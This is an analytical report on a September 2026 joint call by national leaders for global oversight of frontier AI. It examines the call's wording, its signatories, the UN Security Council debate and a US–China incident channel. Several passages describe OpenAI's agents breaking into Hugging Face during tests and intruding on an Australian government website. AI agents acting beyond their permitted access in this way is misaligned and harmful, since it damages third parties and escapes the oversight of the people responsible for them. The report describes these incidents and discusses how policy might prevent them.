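It is just as uncertain whether the other leaders negotiated over the wording. The text published by the Office of the President of the Republic of Finland has fewer than 250 words, not counting the names. Some phrases read like concessions, though experienced diplomats put such phrases in a first draft so that nobody has to ask for them. The signatories welcome "recently launched initiatives" without naming any, which would suit Carney, Macron and any other leader with a project of their own. They also want to avoid widening the gap between countries in access to AI's benefits, a concern more common in Kenya than in Norway. It is impossible to tell from the final text alone whether Ruto asked for a sentence or Støre guessed what he would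 want.

Less is known about refusals than about any other part of the recruitment. Hallas (2026) reported in the Washington Examiner article *Twenty-nation coalition calls for global oversight body on AI* that major players such as the United States had "abstained". The word is misleading because it suggests an invitation or a vote. Nobody voted, and neither initiator announced that he had approached Trump or Xi Jinping. A leader whose name is missing may have refused, wanted more time, missed a message or never received one.

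Some countries had a plausible reason for not signing. Stanciuc reported that the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, who had replaced Keir Starmer since the G7 summit, said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's coming presidency of the G20. He may therefore not have wanted to be the twenty-third signatory to someone else's statement. Sweden was the only Nordic country missing on 21 September. It had held a general election on 13 September, the day of the dinner in Rovaniemi, so its government may have been busy with other matters.

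### What speed gained and what it cost

The main gain from issuing the Call in September was attention. The AI companies' warnings were only days old, and journalists and heads of government were already coming to New York for the high-level week. A Call in November would have had neither advantage. "We think this will get a lot of attention, and that is good," Støre told NTB.

Stubb and Støre also did not need a complete list by Monday, since their aim, according to NTB, was to collect as much support as possible during the high-level week. They needed enough names to look serious, and could then ask the remaining countries in person. Leaving the Call open made it easy to publish without a country that was still deciding. Waiting for unanimity would have let any hesitant government delay the others.

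A short text with few specifics helped for the same reason. A leader could read it on a phone in about a minute and find little to object to. If Stubb and Støre had proposed a specific capability threshold or named a body to carry out the testing, each government would have had to consult its experts, and some would have asked for changes that the others would have had to approve. Reaching agreement might then have taken months.

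Støre compared AI with nuclear technology, which led to the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency's history partly supports him, since it shows that a general proposal can be a sensible first step. US president Dwight Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the General Assembly in December 1953, long before anyone had settled the details, and it was founded in 1957. But Eisenhower's own country had the bomb, while Stubb and Støre were proposing controls on technology owned by companies in other countries.

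The resulting text was vague, and this showed on the first day, when Støre told NTB that the Call "really says two things". He said companies must take responsibility, with routines for internal control and inspection and a way to stop dangerous development and raise the alarm, and countries need to cooperate on standards, openness and incident reporting. He left out the third request in the published text, for UN members to explore a new institution. The text also calls for independent evaluation, which is more demanding than internal inspection, and contains nothing about stopping development. Støre may have been describing an earlier draft, or speaking loosely while travelling.

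Others had trouble with it too. According to NTB's summary, which the Norwegian broadcaster NRK reprinted, the new institution would summon states that cross the agreed limits. In the English text, it would convene states when an AI model's capabilities cross a threshold. A government might well agree to what sounds like an emergency meeting in the English text but refuse what sounds like a court for offenders in the Norwegian summary.

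Even Stubb's own statement differed between the Norwegian and Finnish versions. The Norwegian version presents a choice between competing, cooperating and slowing development down, while the Finnish version has withdrawing as the third option. He recommends cooperation in both, but only Norwegian readers could conclude that he was setting aside the slowdown that some of the AI companies' leaders had just asked for. Someone would probably have compared the translations if there had been another week.

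A week was also too short for parliamentary debates in twenty countries or a round of comments from scientists, companies and civil society. That matters less for a political statement than for a law, because the signatories made no commitment they could not reverse. Malcolm Langford, the Oslo law professor, suspected a less flattering reason for the hurry. He told Eriksen that politicians need to show they are getting a grip on the situation, while knowing that they have no power over free American companies. Morten Goodwin, the AI professor, saw the Call as more proof that Europe prefers to regulate than to innovate, though he accepted that such appeals can have some value in the long run.

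Langford's suspicion is partly fair, but a wish to be seen acting would not explain why Støre spent a week telephoning governments around the world when a joint press conference with Stubb in Rovaniemi would have been enough. The more serious weakness is that the leaders agreed to act before they agreed on which forum to use. Carney had his own board in mind, the text refers to the members of the UN, and Støre was already looking to the G7. When NTB asked who would be responsible for taking the matter forward, Støre said he did not want to conclude on that yet, and that it might happen within the UN or in a more regional setting.

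## 21 September: what the statement says and who signed it

The Office of the President of the Republic of Finland published the English text of the Call online just before noon New York time on Monday 21 September, and added remarks by the two initiators a few minutes later. The text has six short explanatory paragraphs, three numbered requests and a list of names. It is dated "September 2026", without a day, and other leaders could still join.

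Støre used his launch statement to put pressure on the companies. He said that he and several other leaders were now making it clear that the most advanced models need better control, which takes political action and clear expectations that technology companies accept responsibility. Stubb spoke more about humanity than about companies. In the Norwegian version that Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen quoted, he called AI the technology that will matter most in human history, but in the Finnish announcement he called it one of humanity's greatest technological changes. In both versions, he said people should be in the driver's seat.

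Støre also said that development of the most advanced models must proceed at a pace that lets people keep control of it. None of the Call's three requests concerns pace, so a company could meet them all and still release models as fast as it liked, provided it tested each one.

### The diagnosis

The signatories begin with the benefits of AI, which they list as better lives, scientific progress and stronger economies. They then say that frontier models pose "serious risks to safety and security if not appropriately managed". With that condition, even a government keen to attract AI investment can accept the wording.

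The signatories then give two pieces of evidence. One is the recent behaviour of AI systems, probably above all the July break-in at Hugging Face. The other is a warning from "leading scientists and executives" that development could outpace people's ability to manage the risks. The signatories report this warning without fully endorsing it, a distinction that news coverage dropped. *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026), an AFP story in The Jakarta Post, attributes the warning to the leaders themselves and says they urge "binding safety measures", although the word "binding" is not in the Call.

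The signatories also don't name the harms they fear. Stubb was more specific in an interview with Politico. According to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026), an article on a Turkish-language news site, he mentioned the development of biological weapons, cyberattacks by AI agents, and lethal attacks with AI-controlled weapons. Leaving these out of the Call matters in practice because a test has to target a particular harm. Checking whether a model could help someone make a pathogen takes different skills from checking whether it will break out of a test environment. But naming the harms might have lost the Call a signature or two. Türkiye, which exports armed drones, might have hesitated over a sentence about AI weapons.

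### Human direction, oversight and control

The firmest sentence in the Call is "AI must remain under human direction, oversight and control". It applies to all AI, not only frontier models, but makes nobody responsible for the result.

The signatories do not define direction, oversight or control. In ordinary use, direction means that people decide what a system is for, oversight that they can see what it is doing, and control that they can correct or stop it. A company can have one without another. In the July incident, OpenAI had direction and, in the end, control, but for some time it lacked oversight. It had given the agents their tasks, and it was able to stop the tests on 19 July after a security alert, but it did not connect the agents' activity with the attack on Hugging Face until the next day. According to Perspektif's account of an investigation by researchers at METR and Redwood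 Research, two AI safety organisations, about 700 agents took part in the attack.

"Remain" is optimistic, because three paragraphs earlier the signatories describe AI systems gaining access to places where they should not have been.

The next sentence, that people must develop and use AI in line with international law, adds no new rule. International law mostly binds states, so it reaches AI companies through the laws of the countries where they operate. The sentence applies more directly to armies, because the law of armed conflict covers a weapon whatever software guides it.

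### The request to companies

The signatories first ask companies, none of which signed the statement, to develop "transparent safety protocols" that include mandatory testing before release and independent evaluation. They also want qualified evaluators to have enough access to assess the risks.

The signatories ask for "mandatory" tests but do not say who would require them. Perhaps each company would write into its own protocol that it will release no model untested. That would add little to the voluntary commitments that AI companies made at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, when, as Perspektif recalls, they promised to set up frameworks for assessing risks and to define thresholds for unacceptable dangers. Or perhaps governments would pass laws that oblige companies to test, in which case the signatories should have addressed the request to themselves and their parliaments. Norway, at least,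 seems to have had laws in mind, because its digitalisation minister argued for stronger regulation that same evening.

The EU's AI Act already requires a company that offers one of the most capable general-purpose models in the EU to evaluate it and report serious incidents, wherever the company has its headquarters. The company does much of this evaluation itself, so the main addition would be the independent evaluator. A signatory outside Europe would usually have to pass a law before it could impose such requirements.

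Such a law would need to define which models it covers and how to decide who counts as a qualified evaluator. It would also need to give evaluators a right of access, since they and a company protecting its trade secrets would interpret "sufficient access" differently. Finally, it would need a rule for models that fail. The signatories ask for testing but don't set a standard that models must meet, so a company could test a model, publish alarming results and release it anyway without doing anything the Call rules out.

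Testing before release would not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face either, because it happened during OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, which the company ran without some of the safeguards in its public products. Preventing a repetition would require a rule on how companies contain their models during testing, and the Call has none. Independent evaluators might have noticed the problem sooner, but even afterwards the researchers from METR and Redwood could examine only a limited period, and there was too much data for them to identify everything the agents had done.

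### The request to governments and regional organisations

The signatories ask governments and regional organisations for common standards, more transparency (including shared reports of serious safety incidents) and access to expertise for countries in every region. Nearly all the signatories lead or represent a government, so they could do most of this themselves.

The statement uses mild verbs. Governments should "further develop and coordinate" standards, and any government with its own project could take "further" to mean that it has already begun. Incident reporting is the most practical item. Governments would have to agree on what makes an incident serious, and companies would have to tell at least one government what had happened. Part of each report would also have to stay secret, because a description of a weakness can help the next attacker. The Norwegian news agency NTB described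 "a system" for sharing incidents in its summary of the Call, but the signatories ask only for "shared reporting", which two governments could do by email.

The strongest verb in this request, "ensure", applies to its most expensive promise, which is that countries in all regions will have access to "scientific capacity, expertise and trusted evaluation". In a country without its own AI laboratories, that could mean computers, trained staff and evaluators whom both the government and the developers trust, but the Call does not specify who would pay for them.

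The phrase "regional organisations" fits the EU best, though it could also include the African Union or the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The European Commission proposes EU laws and enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. Ursula von der Leyen's signature may matter more than most of the others because the Commission, which she leads, can already demand information from the companies concerned.

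### The request to UN members

The most ambitious request is also the most weakly worded. The signatories ask UN members to "build on existing international mechanisms and explore creating an international institution". A state can explore creating an institution by discussing one, even if it then rejects the idea. Stubb went further in the Finnish announcement, encouraging UN members to act so that the world would have such bodies. He used the plural, so he may have had several bodies in mind rather than one new agency.

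The institution would be able to "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". "Enable" is a cautious word, because an AI institution could enable verification merely by publishing methods and leaving the checking to states. The IAEA, which Støre uses as a parallel, sends its own inspectors to nuclear sites. Stanciuc's paraphrase has the institution "verify compliance" itself and describes the thresholds as "agreed-upon", although the signatories do not say who would set them.

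The English text and Stubb's Finnish paraphrase both say that states meet when a model crosses a threshold. NTB's summary says that the institution summons the offending states, so NTB probably made a mistake when condensing the sentence. Eriksen reprinted the summary unchanged a week later.

The institution would depend on earlier work by companies and governments. Evaluators would have to test a model before anyone could know it had crossed a threshold, and results from two countries would be of little use unless both used the same standards. A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and the Call does not require anyone to test it until release, so states might convene long after the model had reached the threshold.

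### The signatories

The table shows who signed on 21 September. The UN sorts its members into five regional groups, mainly for elections to its bodies, and these groups give a rough measure of how widely support was spread.

| Country or body | Signatory on 21 September | UN regional group | EU, G7 or G20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | Jonas Gahr Støre, prime minister | Western European and Others | – |
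| Finland | Alexander Stubb, president; Petteri Orpo, prime minister | Western European and Others | EU |
| Australia | Anthony Albanese, prime minister | Western European and Others | G20 |
| Bahrain | Abdullatif bin Rashid Al Zayani, foreign minister | Asia-Pacific | – |
| Canada | Mark Carney, prime minister | Western European and Others | G7, G20 |
| Denmark | Mette Frederiksen, prime minister | Western European and Others | EU |
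| Estonia | Kristen Michal, prime minister | Eastern European | EU |
| European Commission | Ursula von der Leyen, president | – | EU executive |
| Germany | Friedrich Merz, chancellor | Western European and Others | EU, G7, G20 |
| Iceland | Kristrún Frostadóttir, prime minister | Western European and Others | – |
| Ireland | Micheál Martin, prime minister | Western European and Others | EU |
| Kazakhstan | Kassym-Jomart Tokayev, president | Asia-Pacific | – |
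| Kenya | William Ruto, president | African | – |
| Latvia | Edgars Rinkēvičs, president | Eastern European | EU |
| Moldova | Maia Sandu, president | Eastern European | – |
| Netherlands | Rob Jetten, prime minister | Western European and Others | EU |
| Singapore | Lawrence Wong, prime minister | Asia-Pacific | – |
| South Africa | Cyril Ramaphosa, president | African | G20 |
| Spain | Pedro Sánchez, prime minister | Western European and Others | EU |
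| Türkiye | Hakan Fidan, foreign minister | Western European and Others (also Asia-Pacific) | G20 |
| United Arab Emirates | Abdullah bin Zayed Al Nahyan, deputy prime minister and foreign minister | Asia-Pacific | – |

The statement has 22 signatories: 12 heads of government, six heads of state, three foreign ministers and the president of the European Commission, Ursula von der Leyen. The 21 national signatories represent 20 countries because two of them are Finns.

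Among the heads of state, Ruto and Ramaphosa also run their governments, whereas Latvia's president, Rinkēvičs, leaves most executive decisions to the prime minister. His signature is therefore weaker evidence of what the Latvian government will do than Merz's is of what the German government will do.

The signatories at the launch included eight of the EU's 27 member states, two G7 countries (Canada and Germany) and five of the 19 countries in the G20, whose other members are the EU and the African Union. The 20 signatories have about half a billion inhabitants in total, about 6% of the world's population.

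### Whether they were a Western club

Zeff and colleagues wrote that "a club of Western presidents and prime ministers" was leading the push for global controls. That description of the leaders is fair, since Støre, Stubb, Carney and Macron all govern Western countries.

It is less accurate for the signatories. Eleven of the 20 countries belong to the UN's Western group, including Türkiye, which also takes part in the Asia-Pacific group. Three are in the Eastern European group, four in the Asia-Pacific group and two in the African group. On a looser, political definition of the West, Estonia and Latvia also count because they are in the EU and NATO, and Moldova is trying to join the EU. The other seven, about a third of the list, are Bahrain, Kazakhstan, Kenya, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. South Africa and the Emirates are also members of BRICS, a group of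 large emerging economies that includes China and Russia.

Their support looks somewhat weaker, though, because all three foreign ministers on the list come from these seven countries, while every Western government signed through a president or prime minister. No country in Latin America or the Caribbean signed at the launch, and only two of Africa's 54 did. The Hague Insider's sympathetic article, *21 countries across Europe, Africa, Asia and Australia push for tougher AI* (2026), left North America out of its headline, although Carney was the most prominent recruit.

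### Why the counts differ

At least four different figures for the number of countries appeared within a week of the launch. The Finnish president's office gave 20 on 21 September. The Dutch government published its own copy of the Call the next day, and Stanciuc and The Hague Insider then both reported 21. A press report of 24 September counted 22, including Austria and France. On 25 September, Perspektif found that the updated list on the Norwegian government's website included representatives of 26 countries, as well as von der Leyen.

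These figures can all be right, because the list was growing. Perspektif dates France's support to 23 September. Austria may have joined on 22 September, though that date is a guess. It would then be the twenty-first country on the Dutch list, and France the twenty-second. At least four more countries must then have joined by the morning of 25 September, unless the press report of 24 September relied on an old list. Perspektif mentions France separately from the 26, so France could be the twenty-seventh, but it was more likely one of the 26.

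Other discrepancies are miscounts. The German newspaper Die Welt, which also published Stubb's interview, wrote of Germany and 21 other countries, a total of 22. It probably counted the names, including the second Finn and the president of the Commission. The Hague Insider also seems to have started with 22 before settling on 21. On 28 September, Eriksen still gave the number of leaders as 22, while the summary above the article gave it as Støre and 22 others, or 23 in all.

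The official copies also differed. The Norwegian government added names to its document without changing the file name, while the Finnish president's office kept the 22 names from the launch on its page, so France was missing from the Finnish list.

The latest known total is 26 countries, with no further endorsements known between 25 September and early December. Stubb and Støre gained about six countries in four days, including France, whose support was especially important. France is a nuclear power, a G7 member and the home of Mistral AI, and it was the first of the Security Council's five permanent members to back the Call.

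### The countries that stayed away

On 22 September Stanciuc named six large AI powers that had not signed: the United States, China, the United Kingdom, France, Japan and India. France joined the next day. On 25 September Perspektif still listed the United States, China and the United Kingdom as absent, along with Italy and Poland. Von der Leyen's signature does not cover Italy or Poland, because she signed as president of the Commission and not on behalf of the member states.

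The United States does not think AI needs global controls, while China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). Their absences from the list of signatories therefore probably have different causes. The United States had an obvious reason not to sign, since it rejects global controls. China's reason is harder to see, because the signatories addressed their proposal for a new institution to the members of the UN. No document explains why China is not on the list or shows that anybody invited it.

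The United States and China have both signed a text about frontier AI before. At Bletchley Park in England, in November 2023, they and 26 other countries, including the United Kingdom, France, Italy, Japan and India, agreed with the EU that they needed to cooperate internationally to understand and manage the risks of the most advanced models. Ten of the Call's 20 original countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, but Norway and Finland did not. The declaration contained no demand for mandatory testing and no plan for a new institution. Stubb and Støre asked for more and started with fewer countries, but they had only a week to find them, whereas the British government had invited countries to its summit months in advance.

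Britain is the only absentee with a documented plan of its own, a global AI agreement that Burnham hopes to broker during its G20 presidency in 2027. The G20 includes the United States, China, India, Japan and Italy, so his talks would involve most of the governments that Stubb and Støre lacked. But those governments disagree with one another, and G20 leaders adopt their texts by consensus, so a single member that objects to global controls can weaken or remove a sentence.

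Norway and Finland have no seats of their own in the G20. If Burnham tried to turn any part of the Call into a G20 agreement, support for it would have to come from Australia, Canada, Germany, South Africa and Türkiye, together with France and the EU.

But the plan does not fully explain why Burnham did not sign. Stanciuc mentioned it alongside Britain's absence but did not report that Burnham had given it as a reason. Carney signed while promoting his own "technology stability" board, and France joined while pursuing AI in the Security Council, so Burnham could also have signed the Call and kept preparing for the G20.

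For Japan, India and Sweden no reason is on record.

### "What does a call change?"

On the evening of the launch, an interviewer on the NRK radio programme Dagsnytt 18 asked Micaelsen, the digitalisation minister, what a call changes. Micaelsen replied that Norway had no alternatives and that AI affects the whole world. He called AI a "fantastic technology" that needs stronger regulation so that people can use it safely, according to Aas and Revheim-Rafaelsen.

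This is a weak answer. Norway's lack of a better means does not show that this one works, and a minister could defend almost any gesture the same way. Micaelsen could have made a better case from the requests. Norway and its co-signatories do not need American or Chinese consent to tell one another about serious incidents they know of, or to train evaluators in countries that have none. The companies will also have legal duties in Norway when the AI Act takes effect there, whatever Washington thinks of global controls.

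Not all the critics wanted less regulation. Goodwin told Eriksen that he too would like to regulate the large technology companies, and that Europe could use more innovation. The two aims fit together, because a European government could regulate a leading European developer directly. But building such a company would take years, and the signatories had asked industry, governments and society to act immediately.

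Støre did not dispute the larger objection. At the launch he had said that much would depend on the United States and China, and a week later he acknowledged to Eriksen that international control cannot succeed without them.

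## 21 to 25 September: the UN General Assembly and the Trump–Xi meeting

The Call appeared on Monday 21 September, as leaders were arriving in New York for the General Assembly. France was about to chair a Security Council meeting on AI, and Donald Trump was preparing to receive Xi Jinping in Washington. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026) gives the dates of Xi's visit as 23 to 25 September, and the White House's *President Trump, First Lady Conclude Historic China State Visit* (2026) confirms that it ended on the 25th.

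| Date | Events concerning AI |
|---|---|
| Sunday 20 September | US and Chinese officials discuss AI in New York; Støre travels to Canada |
| Monday 21 September | Stubb and Støre publish the Call shortly before noon, New York time; Støre is probably in Ottawa |
| Tuesday 22 September | The General Assembly's general debate opens |
| Wednesday 23 September | The Security Council meets on frontier AI; France joins the Call; Xi lands near Washington |
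| Thursday 24 September | Trump and Xi hold talks at the White House |
| Friday 25 September | Xi's visit ends; the White House publishes the results late at night |
| Saturday 26 September | The Chinese foreign ministry publishes its own list of results |

### Ottawa and New York

Støre seems to have spent launch day in Ottawa meeting with Mark Carney. He could have seen Carney in New York a day or two later, so the separate trip suggests he wanted more time than the UN week would allow.

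High-level week makes it easier for a government to promote a text, because a prime minister can meet dozens of other leaders within a few streets instead of calling them, usually for a short conversation each. Stubb and Støre arrived with a finished text that was short enough to read during such a meeting. They had already published it, so a new supporter could accept or decline it but could hardly ask for additions.

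The method seems to have worked, since the number of countries rose from 20 on Monday to 26 by Friday morning. But some of the six new countries may have been considering the Call before anyone reached New York.

According to the Center on International Cooperation, 128 of the 194 statements in the general debate mentioned AI, compared with only five statements four years earlier. Even if every signatory was among the 128, about a hundred delegations raised AI without having joined the Call. But the UN's summary of the debate listed equitable access alongside control and accountability, and a government that mainly wants computers and trained staff can speak about AI without wanting mandatory tests.

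So much interest also meant that the statement had to compete for press coverage. Euronews' *Leaders push for AI safeguards as Trump touts 'Super Intelligence'* (2026), published as the first day of the debate ended in New York, covered the leaders' demands alongside Trump's new name for the technology. By Wednesday, reporters also had a Security Council meeting and a Chinese state visit to cover.

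### The Security Council on 23 September

France called the meeting as president of the Security Council for September. A French diplomatic source had announced the plan on 14 September, according to Lecourrier.vn's *IA : potentielle réunion du conseil de sécurité de l'ONU* (2026). Stubb and Støre had reportedly agreed on the Call only the evening before, at the dinner in Rovaniemi, so the Call almost certainly did not prompt the French meeting.

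According to the Center on International Cooperation, the Council had discussed AI in earlier years, but this was its first meeting specifically on the safety risks of increasingly capable systems, including the loss of human control. France argued that the subject was a matter of peace and security because AI makes it easier to obtain cyber, biological and chemical expertise that has both peaceful and harmful uses.

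Four guests spoke before the members did. According to the Brussels Times' *AI executives to address UN Security Council on Wednesday* (2026), Yoshua Bengio, co-chair of the UN's scientific panel, was due to speak first, followed by Sam Altman of OpenAI, and then Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Clément Delangue of Hugging Face, both by video.

Amodei told the Council that poorly managed AI "could be a risk to humanity as a whole", according to Reuters' *AI Leaders Warn UN of Security Risks as Systems Grow More Powerful* (2026). He asked the members to put aside their differences and said that no leader, company or nation could manage the technology alone. Altman said that accountable governments had to shape the most important decisions, which laboratories in San Francisco could not make by themselves. In June the two men had asked the G7 for arrangements among democracies, but now they were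 asking China and Russia for help too. As guests of the Security Council, they would have found it hard to propose leaving out two of its permanent members.

Delangue's evidence gave less support to tighter control. His company was the victim of the July break-in by OpenAI's agents, and he told the Council that it had defended itself with AI. It had relied on a Chinese model because comparable American tools came with more restrictions. Safeguards that stop a model from helping attackers can also stop it from helping defenders, who often need the same knowledge. The Call asks for testing and doesn't prescribe any particular restriction, so this would be a problem for whoever had to write the standards rather than an objection to the text.

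The members then gave their positions. The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026). He urged states to write rules together within the UN and to establish a global mechanism for governing AI. This is close to what Stubb and Støre wanted, and France joined the Call the same day.

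Britain's foreign secretary said that governments must ensure that AI is safe and companies are transparent, and must get better at preventing accidents. The foreign secretary added that people would gain the full benefits of AI only once regulation was in place. Much of this overlaps with the Call's requests to companies and governments, so Britain is unlikely to have stayed off the list because it disagreed with them. Prime Minister Burnham's own plans for the G20 remain a likelier reason.

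The Russian representative also wanted people to keep control of AI, but he said that each state should decide on its own domestic controls and that any international dialogue must be inclusive, intergovernmental and based on consensus. Consensus would let any participant block a decision. Talks strictly between governments could exclude the companies whose chief executives had just briefed the Council.

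Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that the rapid development of frontier AI was no reason to pause it. The Center on International Cooperation quotes his warning that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called for solidarity and for equal attention to development and security. The Center describes the American and Chinese positions as opposites.

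There was less disagreement about human control itself. The Russian representative could have accepted the Call's sentence on it, but he and Kratsios resisted giving an outside body a say in how states exercise that control. Russia and the United States both have a veto, so the Council could not have made a binding decision to create such a body that week. The meeting was in any case a briefing, held to hear speakers and exchange views, and Xinhua reported no decision at the end.

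While the Council was meeting, Australia's prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York about the OpenAI agent's intrusion into an Australian government website. Reuters reported that it had happened in June, a month before the attack on Hugging Face, and that some of the material involved was not public. Other governments learned of it from a press conference about three months after it happened. The signatories' request for shared incident reports is meant to shorten such delays.

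### The talks between Washington and Beijing

The US and Chinese governments had been preparing for months to talk about AI. At the Beijing summit in May, Trump invited Xi to the White House for 24 September, Asia Times (2026) reported at the time. The two leaders also discussed AI regulation at the summit. On 21 July the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that officials would meet about AI before the visit. They were to discuss the risks of frontier models and the tensions caused by competition over them. The meeting would be the first US–China dialogue on AI under the Trump administration.

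The treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, led the American side. On 16 September Curi and Caputo (2026), in *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*, reported that Washington was willing to discuss dangers common to both countries in talks that weekend. Bessent met the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, in New York on Sunday 20 September. Bessent told reporters afterwards that the United States had proposed a "notification mechanism" for AI incidents that could affect national security.

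He argued that the world's first and second AI powers needed more transparency between them, as with any cross-border activity. *Bessent* (Sedensky, 2026) also quotes George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, who thought the mechanism set a precedent that other countries might follow. His view was a little premature, because *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) pointed out the next morning that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted. The Chinese state news agency mentioned only issues "relating to AI".

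The two sides also kept American export controls on chips out of the AI talks, according to Stanciuc. Those controls affect how much computing power Chinese developers can buy, so excluding them removed the hardest subject and the most valuable concession Washington could have offered in exchange for restraint. Trump was still resisting any slowdown, arguing that it would help China catch up. Bessent could propose a warning system without contradicting him, because neither country would have to slow down to take part.

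### What Trump and Xi said and agreed

Xi landed on Wednesday 23 September, and Trump met him at the airport. At the White House the next morning, Xi said the two countries had the ability and the responsibility to "ensure the development of AI is always under human control". Trump said they would discuss security, technology and AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi kick off state visit amid tensions over AI, trade* (2026) listed Altman, who had appeared at the Security Council the day before, among the guests expected at that evening's state dinner.

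The fullest account of the talks comes from Xinhua, China's state news agency. According to its *Xi-Trump summit provides new strategic guidance for China-US ties* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate. He wanted them to use their respective strengths instead of guarding against each other, and again asked that AI stay under human control. Trump stressed the importance of continuing the dialogue and called AI a technology that bears on the future of humanity. Because this is a state agency's summary of Trump's remarks, the wording should not carry much weight, but the general message fits what Trump's government did next.

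The White House published its fact sheet on the visit, *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), at 11:29 on Friday night, Washington time. The Chinese foreign ministry published its list of eight results on Saturday. AI is seventh on that list, after drug enforcement and before two giant pandas for the zoo in Atlanta.

Both governments announced that they would hold a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and open a bilateral channel of communication for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) printed both versions of the announcement, which differ slightly. In the American version, the countries had "established" the dialogue and would hold its next session "by November 2026". In the Chinese version, they had agreed to establish it and would hold the session "in November". Both governments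 called it the "next" exchange, so they were probably counting the September talks as the first.

The versions also use different names for the technology. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and prefers "super intelligence", or SI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported the White House's statement that both sides had agreed to use Trump's term, but the Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout its English text. The difference could cause practical problems, because specialists normally use "superintelligence" for a system far more capable than people, which is not what Trump means by it. If officials ever have to decide whether an event is an "SI incident", they will need to know whether the term covers the models already in use.

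They will also need to know what counts as an incident. Berkowitz noted that it was unclear which events would be serious enough for the channel and what each side would have to tell the other. The US government may also be slow to learn of an incident, because private companies run most American AI systems and a company may itself take some time to notice what its agents are doing. Some people compared the channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, when each government could be expected to know about its own missiles.

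The summer's incidents show how little the channel might cover. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, an American developer's system harmed another company, not the Chinese state. In the Australian case, the victim was a government outside the arrangement. As Bessent described the channel, Washington would have had to tell Beijing about either incident only if it judged that national security was at stake, and it might well have decided to say nothing. Neither the Australian government nor any signatory of the Call would have received a message through the channel.

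Hunnicutt and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi wrap up summit with tea and tour of US archives*, called the visit heavy on symbolism and light on substance, though they noted that both leaders had identified AI as an area for cooperation. Wu (2026), in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*, also found no major breakthrough but cited experts who thought that working groups could keep problems from escalating. These assessments seem fair for AI, since the two governments had created a way to talk in a crisis but had accepted no limit on what their companies build.

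### Whether Stubb and Støre timed the Call for the meeting

The Call appeared three days before Trump and Xi's talks, which raises the suspicion that its initiators timed it deliberately. They must have known the date of the talks, which had been public since May, and anyone who followed the subject could have read in July that AI would be on the agenda. Støre's complaint to the Wall Street Journal about Trump's rivalry with China adds to the suspicion.

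None of this shows that the Trump–Xi meeting determined the publication date. Støre's complaint was about American policy, and he could have made it at any time. At the launch, he said he planned to use the UN week to promote the Call, and NTB's account of the recruitment gives the same purpose.

The order of events doesn't settle the question either. Stubb and Støre reportedly had the idea on 13 September, within days of the warnings from the AI companies. The General Assembly was the next large gathering of leaders, and the day before it opened was about the earliest they could have had a respectable list of signatories. So even if they had timed the Call only for the UN, it would have appeared on the same Monday, three days before the White House talks.

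The Call was poorly timed if it was meant to influence what Trump and Xi agreed. Bessent had announced his proposal on Sunday evening, and he and the US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, had said that the groundwork for Thursday was done. The Call came out about half a day later. It was addressed to companies, governments and UN members in general, and did not single out Washington or Beijing. A government hoping to change a summit's agenda would usually write to the participants, and would do so earlier.

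Stubb and Støre may have had the less ambitious aim of giving journalists preparing to write about Trump and Xi fresh evidence that twenty other countries wanted more than a bilateral arrangement. They would surely have welcomed that effect, but the evidence suggests that they chose the date because of the UN week and knew the White House meeting was an added advantage. The Security Council meeting was nearer and more closely related. It was also the event Stanciuc mentioned at the time, describing the Call on Tuesday as coming a day before the Council met.

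ChinaTechNews.com introduced the US–China agreement as coming "after weeks of growing calls" for stricter regulation, and that pressure may have made both leaders keener to announce something. The incident channel resembles the Call's request for shared incident reports, but it cannot have come from the Call because the American proposal was public first. At most, the Call could have made the proposal slightly more attractive to Beijing, and Chinese officials had enough reasons of their own to accept it.

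### The two powers and the Call

Kratsios's speech to the Security Council, two days after the Call appeared, was the closest thing to an American response. He spoke in a debate that France had called, and he did not name Stubb, Støre or their text when he warned about global governance. But he in effect rejected their third request, for an international institution that sets standards and enables verification, because most people would understand that as global governance of AI.

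The Chinese position was friendlier and vaguer. Xi offered human control as a principle for China and the United States. His phrase could have come from the Call, but the idea was common by then. At the Council, Fu appealed for international solidarity but did not commit China to any particular institution. Neither the Chinese list of results nor the passage on AI in the American fact sheet mentions the Call or the UN.

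The agreement was encouraging for the signatories in one respect. Trump argues against slowing down because the United States is competing with China, but his own government had now accepted that the two countries share some dangers and should warn each other. Later proposals for a common standard can build on that admission. But the two governments announced nothing about testing before release or independent evaluation. Other countries get no information from the incident channel and have no right to ask for any.

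The Center on International Cooperation saw AI governance advancing at three levels that week: among like-minded states, between Washington and Beijing, and in the UN's new processes, which are open to all states. It thought the other efforts might eventually come together in the UN processes. The General Assembly is the obvious place for that, since no state has a veto there. But an institution founded over American objections would probably have no access to unreleased American models, and without that access it could not verify much.

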